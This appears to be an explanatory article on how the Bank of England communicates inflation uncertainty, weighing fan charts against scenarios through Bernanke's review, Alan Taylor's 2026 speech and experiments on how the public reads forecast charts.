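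The top range would have looked absurd in 2022, and the bottom one would help almost nobody plan. The Bank now uses forecast errors since 2004 but leaves out those from the pandemic, which it regards as exceptional. Leaving them out is defensible, but it is the sort of modelling decision Recht complains about, and the fan will be too narrow if something equally exceptional happens again.

### Bernanke's case against the charts

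After the 2022 failure, the Bank commissioned a review of its forecasting from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In April 2024 he recommended abolishing the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, the public paid them little attention, and the Bank could convey their useful content more directly. He wanted the Bank to publish scenarios, which show how the economy might develop if particular things happened.

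Bernanke's complaint about the charts' foundations has some merit. When forecasters take the width from past errors and a committee then adjusts the shape by judgement, the resulting probabilities are hard to interpret, because they no longer summarise past errors and the committee's nine members, who have different opinions, may not share them. But his other two complaints are about charts more than about ranges. The Federal Reserve publishes its average past errors in a table, and the Bank could state a range in a sentence. If few people look at the charts, the Bank has a reason to put the range somewhere more prominent.

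*Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), a survey from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that fan charts also cannot show two separate clusters of likely outcomes. Suppose that a war is equally likely to end soon, leaving inflation near 2%, or to drag on and push it to about 6%. A fan centred on the average would be darkest around 4%, although hardly anyone expects that rate. The scenarios that Bernanke prefers could show both outcomes separately.

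Economists who follow the Bank disagreed about what should come next. The results from Aikman and colleagues are more favourable to the inflation fan charts than Bernanke's assessment was. Charles Bean, a former deputy governor, and Michael McMahon, an Oxford economist who once worked at the Bank, wanted more varied scenarios. In November 2025 the Bank published one scenario with higher inflation and one with lower, but both implied interest rates very close to those in the central projection, as MNI's *BOE Needs More Varied Scenarios* reported. Meanwhile, Alan Taylor, a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, was warning of a recession that might require rate cuts of up to one percentage point.

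### Three scenarios and no central forecast

In October 2025, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues announced in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep the fan charts "for now", with widths based on past forecast errors. The Committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead of skewing the fan. The central forecast had once represented the Committee's best collective judgement, but now a majority only had to agree that it was a reasonable baseline.

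In early 2026, war in the Middle East disrupted supplies of oil and gas. The April issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave no central forecast on which to base a fan chart. Instead, it set out three scenarios, which differed in the path of energy prices and in how much workers and firms would push up wages and other prices in response (what economists call second-round effects).

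| Scenario | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow market expectations | None | A little over 3.5% at the end of 2026, then a little below 2% |
| B | Stay higher for longer | Modest | A little over 3.5% at the end of 2026, then close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Over 6% in early 2027, then about 2.5% |

The Committee left interest rates at 3.75% and did not give the probability of any scenario.

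Three months later, the July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) brought back the central projection, placing it between a milder scenario and an adverse one and drawing fans around it. The report warned that the three paths did not reflect the full distribution of risks. The Committee thought inflation was more likely to come in above the projection than below it, but the fans were symmetric because they were based only on past errors. They left out what the Committee knew about that year's risks, so the probabilities they showed did not fully match its judgement.

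The November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) kept the same arrangement, with a central projection, fan charts, an adverse inflation scenario and a weaker-demand scenario. By then energy prices had risen again, and the Bank had raised its forecast for end-2027 inflation from 2.1% in July to 4.0%. A firm that had treated the July forecast as certain would have had to redo its plans. But the revision was smaller than the typical one-year-ahead forecast error of the previous decade, so the July forecast had always been that uncertain.

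Most other central banks have also kept their fan charts. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* covers 25 of them, and almost three-quarters published fan charts in 2025, only slightly fewer than in 2019. About 45% published scenarios, up from about 25% before the pandemic, and almost 70% discussed risks in words. Some have made their fan charts less prominent. Norway's central bank, for example, opens its report with point forecasts and puts the charts near the end, where it discusses past errors.

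### Taylor's defence

In a June speech, *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) defended both the central forecast and the fan chart. He noted that the Bank had gone without its usual forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Even then it had published a single scenario that represented the Committee's best guess, which none of the three paths in April 2026 did.

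His main argument is that every scenario depends on a central forecast. Staff cannot work out what happens if energy prices are 30% higher than expected without first deciding what they expect. If a report leaves out the central forecast, the scenarios still depend on it, and an error in it will affect them all. He thinks uncertainty also remains when it isn't shown: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". If the Bank shows only a single line, people may think the forecast is precise and lose confidence in the Bank over errors of ordinary size.

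The April report had shown only three of the nine possible combinations of three energy price paths and three strengths of second-round effects. Both assumptions changed from one scenario to the next, so readers could not tell how much of the gap between A and C came from energy prices and how much from second-round effects. Taylor then plotted the other six combinations. One of them, which he called Scenario T, used the Bank's traditional assumptions and ran between A and B. He also passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former Committee member, that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the forecast. In April they would have picked B, although the traditional forecast was T.

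He was more critical of how the Bank had built its central forecast. The Bank assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets, but that path includes a risk premium, so it is often higher than anyone expects rates to be. Assuming higher rates lowers the inflation forecast. To bring it back to about 2%, the Bank had in effect relied on future boosts to demand that never came, and from February 2025 to February 2026 its forecast errors were all in the same direction.

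That kind of bias also makes the fan's stated probabilities wrong. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and the fan's centre is 1 point too high, a band meant to contain 90% of outcomes will contain about 74%. Taylor therefore wants the Bank to consider using an interest rate path from its own models, as Sweden's central bank does.

Taylor makes a stronger case that staff need a central forecast than that the Bank has to publish it. His best reason for publishing is that households and firms want to know the most likely path, and will get one from markets or commentators if the Bank doesn't provide it. He says much less about how many households and firms could read a fan chart.

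### Testing the charts on the public

McMahon, Naylor and colleagues tested that directly in *Anchors aweigh?* (2026). They showed charts of invented inflation forecasts to 300 people chosen to represent the British public and to 75 experts, including financial journalists and central bank staff. The formats included a single line, a fan with 70% and 90% bands, a 99% range, a box-and-whisker plot, a dot plot of nine forecasters' predictions, and a "speedometer" dial with a probability for each zone. The researchers paid participants extra for correct answers. The table gives the results for the public, adjusted for differences between participants.

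| Chart | Ease of understanding (1 to 7) | Found the most likely value | Read a probability correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 5.2 | 80% | No probability shown |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 50% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | No probability shown |
| 99% range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% |
| Box and whisker | 3.9 | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% |

People could still find the central forecast in the fan chart, which addresses a common worry about the format. The single line was the easiest to understand, but half the public thought it showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. With the single line and the dot plot, more than three-quarters of the public gave a definite answer to a probability question that no one could answer from the chart. Nearly all the experts saw that they needed more information.

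McMahon and colleagues conclude that fan charts work best overall. People liked them more than the other charts that showed probabilities. The speedometer scored slightly higher on a combined measure of accuracy, but people disliked it. The 99% range probably did badly because a single very wide band shows little about how likely the values inside it are. Half the public still misread the probability on the fan chart, so the Bank would be wise to print a sentence explaining it next to the chart.

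### After a bad forecast

Their second experiment addressed the worry that ranges weaken a central bank's influence. Ryan Rholes and Luba Petersen had found support for that worry in a laboratory experiment first reported in 2020. People who saw only a point projection kept their expectations closer to the central bank's than people who saw a range did. But central banks publish forecasts for decades and are often wrong, so the new study, which Rholes co-wrote, followed people before and after a forecast error.

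The study had four stages. At each stage, participants predicted inflation for the coming years and gave a range that they thought would almost certainly contain the outcome. The researchers paid them for accuracy.

1. Participants saw twelve years of inflation in an invented economy, together with the central bank's past forecasts.
2. They saw the bank's new forecast, either as a single line or as a fan with a 70% or 90% band.
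3. They learned the first year's actual inflation, which differed from the forecast by an amount and in a direction that the researchers had randomised.
4. They saw the bank's updated forecast, in the same format as before.

The abstract gives the number of participants as 1,600, but the main text describes 1,600 observations from people who each went through the stages twice, which suggests about 800 people.

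Before people saw the bank's forecast, 65% of their predictions for the final year were within half a point of the best possible forecast. That share rose to 90% after they saw the forecast and fell back to 65% after the error. The updated forecast raised it only to 84%, so the bank had lost some of its influence.

The next table shows how the fan chart changed how far, on average, people's predictions for the final year were from the best forecast. An "unlucky" error moved inflation away from where the bank had said it would end up.

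| When people made their predictions | People who saw a fan, compared with people who saw a line |
|---|---|
| Before any error | 0.03 points further away |
| After an error of any kind | 0.01 points closer, which could be chance |
| After an unlucky error | 0.05 points closer |
| After a large unlucky error | 0.12 points closer |
| After a large unlucky error upwards | 0.25 points closer |

The first row is consistent with Rholes and Petersen, though the harm is tiny. In the last row, which matches the Bank's situation in 2022, the fan prevented much of the damage. McMahon and colleagues aptly call this an insurance policy. Averaged over all the errors in the experiment, the fan's benefit afterwards (0.01 points) was smaller than its harm beforehand (0.03). People buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average because they care most about the worst cases, and a central bank may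 reasonably do the same. Once people had seen the updated forecast, the two groups no longer differed by more than chance could explain.

The researchers inferred the bank's credibility from how closely people followed it, and did not ask anyone how much they trusted it. Unlike a real bank, the invented one made the best possible forecasts, and its bands were correct by construction. The 70% and 90% fans protected its credibility about equally well, so the researchers conclude that admitting uncertainty matters more for credibility than getting its extent exactly right. But both bands were accurate, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a bank publishes bands that are too narrow.

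Fans also made people slightly less overconfident. Seeing a 90% fan widened the inflation ranges they chose by about 0.12 points on average, while a 70% fan had little effect. Participants were supposed to choose ranges that would almost certainly contain the outcome, but between 65% and 75% chose one narrower than 1.25 points, the width that contained the middle half of past inflation rates. A 90% range would have been about 3 points wide if inflation followed a bell curve. The study rewarded narrow ranges when they contained the outcome, so some people may have deliberately risked a narrow one, but most people clearly need more than a fan to understand how uncertain inflation is.

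McMahon and colleagues advise central banks not to drop fan charts without a good substitute. They did not report results for scenarios, the Bank's preferred addition, so their study cannot show whether scenarios would protect the Bank as well as fan charts do.

### Deciding with a scenario or a range

Suppose that in April 2026 a charity would have to close a shelter, at a cost of £1 million, if inflation passed 6%. It could avoid this by paying an extra £80,000 for a fixed-price energy contract, which is worthwhile if the chance of inflation passing 6% is above 8%. Scenario C showed that inflation above 6% was possible and how it might come about, but gave no probability. Taylor later explained that staff had set energy prices in C at about the 95th percentile of market expectations, so there was about a 5% chance that energy prices would be even higher. But the chance of inflation above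 6% also depends on wages and everything else that affects prices, so it need not be 5%. A well-calibrated fan chart would have given the charity a much better idea of whether to sign.

The scenario is more useful if the charity can wait. Unlike a fan chart, it links high inflation to energy prices that stay high and to wages that follow them, so the charity can watch both and sign the contract if they start to rise.

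People who set interest rates also need to know why inflation is changing. The Bank for International Settlements' survey gives an example of two scenarios in which inflation rises by the same amount, so a fan chart for inflation would look the same in both. In the first, households spend more and output rises. In the second, productivity grows more slowly and output falls. Raising interest rates would cool an overheated economy in the first scenario but deepen a slowdown in the second.

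Scenarios also depend on assumptions about what the central bank will do. In another of the survey's examples, a surge in demand would add 2 percentage points to inflation if interest rates stayed the same, but only about 1 point if the central bank raised them as usual. Someone shown only the second path might wonder why rates had to rise.

### Whether anyone can score a scenario

People can check over the years how often inflation falls within the fan charts' ranges. A scenario describes only the path inflation would follow if certain things happened. If they don't happen, nobody learns whether the description was right. If inflation does follow the path, it may have done so for other reasons.

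In April, the Bank's near-term forecast, which matched scenarios A and B, put June inflation at about 3%, and scenario C would have been higher. Actual inflation was 2.6%, below all three. With a fan chart, the Bank could have checked whether this fell inside the band and added the result to its forecasting record. The April report gave no probability that inflation would stay within the range of its scenarios, so there was no way to tell whether the result was surprising.

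The Bank can test the "if" part of a scenario by putting the actual energy prices into its models, as it did for the 2021 forecasts. This check is useful but lenient, because a model that misstates how energy prices affect wages will also give a wrong estimate of how much of the forecast error they explain.

Another remedy is to attach probabilities to the scenarios. In *Making scenarios add up*, Bank of England staff compared scenarios A, B and C with the probabilities that British firms gave for inflation a year ahead, and found that all three were needed to cover the risks. *The inaugural Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum*, also from the Bank, describes a related method for estimating how likely each scenario in a set is. Applied to the Federal Reserve's scenarios from before the 2008 financial crisis, this method would have indicated that a deeper downturn was worth exploring.

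Taylor would like the Bank to publish such probabilities. If it had given scenario C a 15% chance and kept publishing adverse scenarios with that probability, outcomes at least as bad as those scenarios should occur about 15% of the time. The Bank's scenarios could then be tested in the same way as its fan charts, though passing the test would require years of outcomes.
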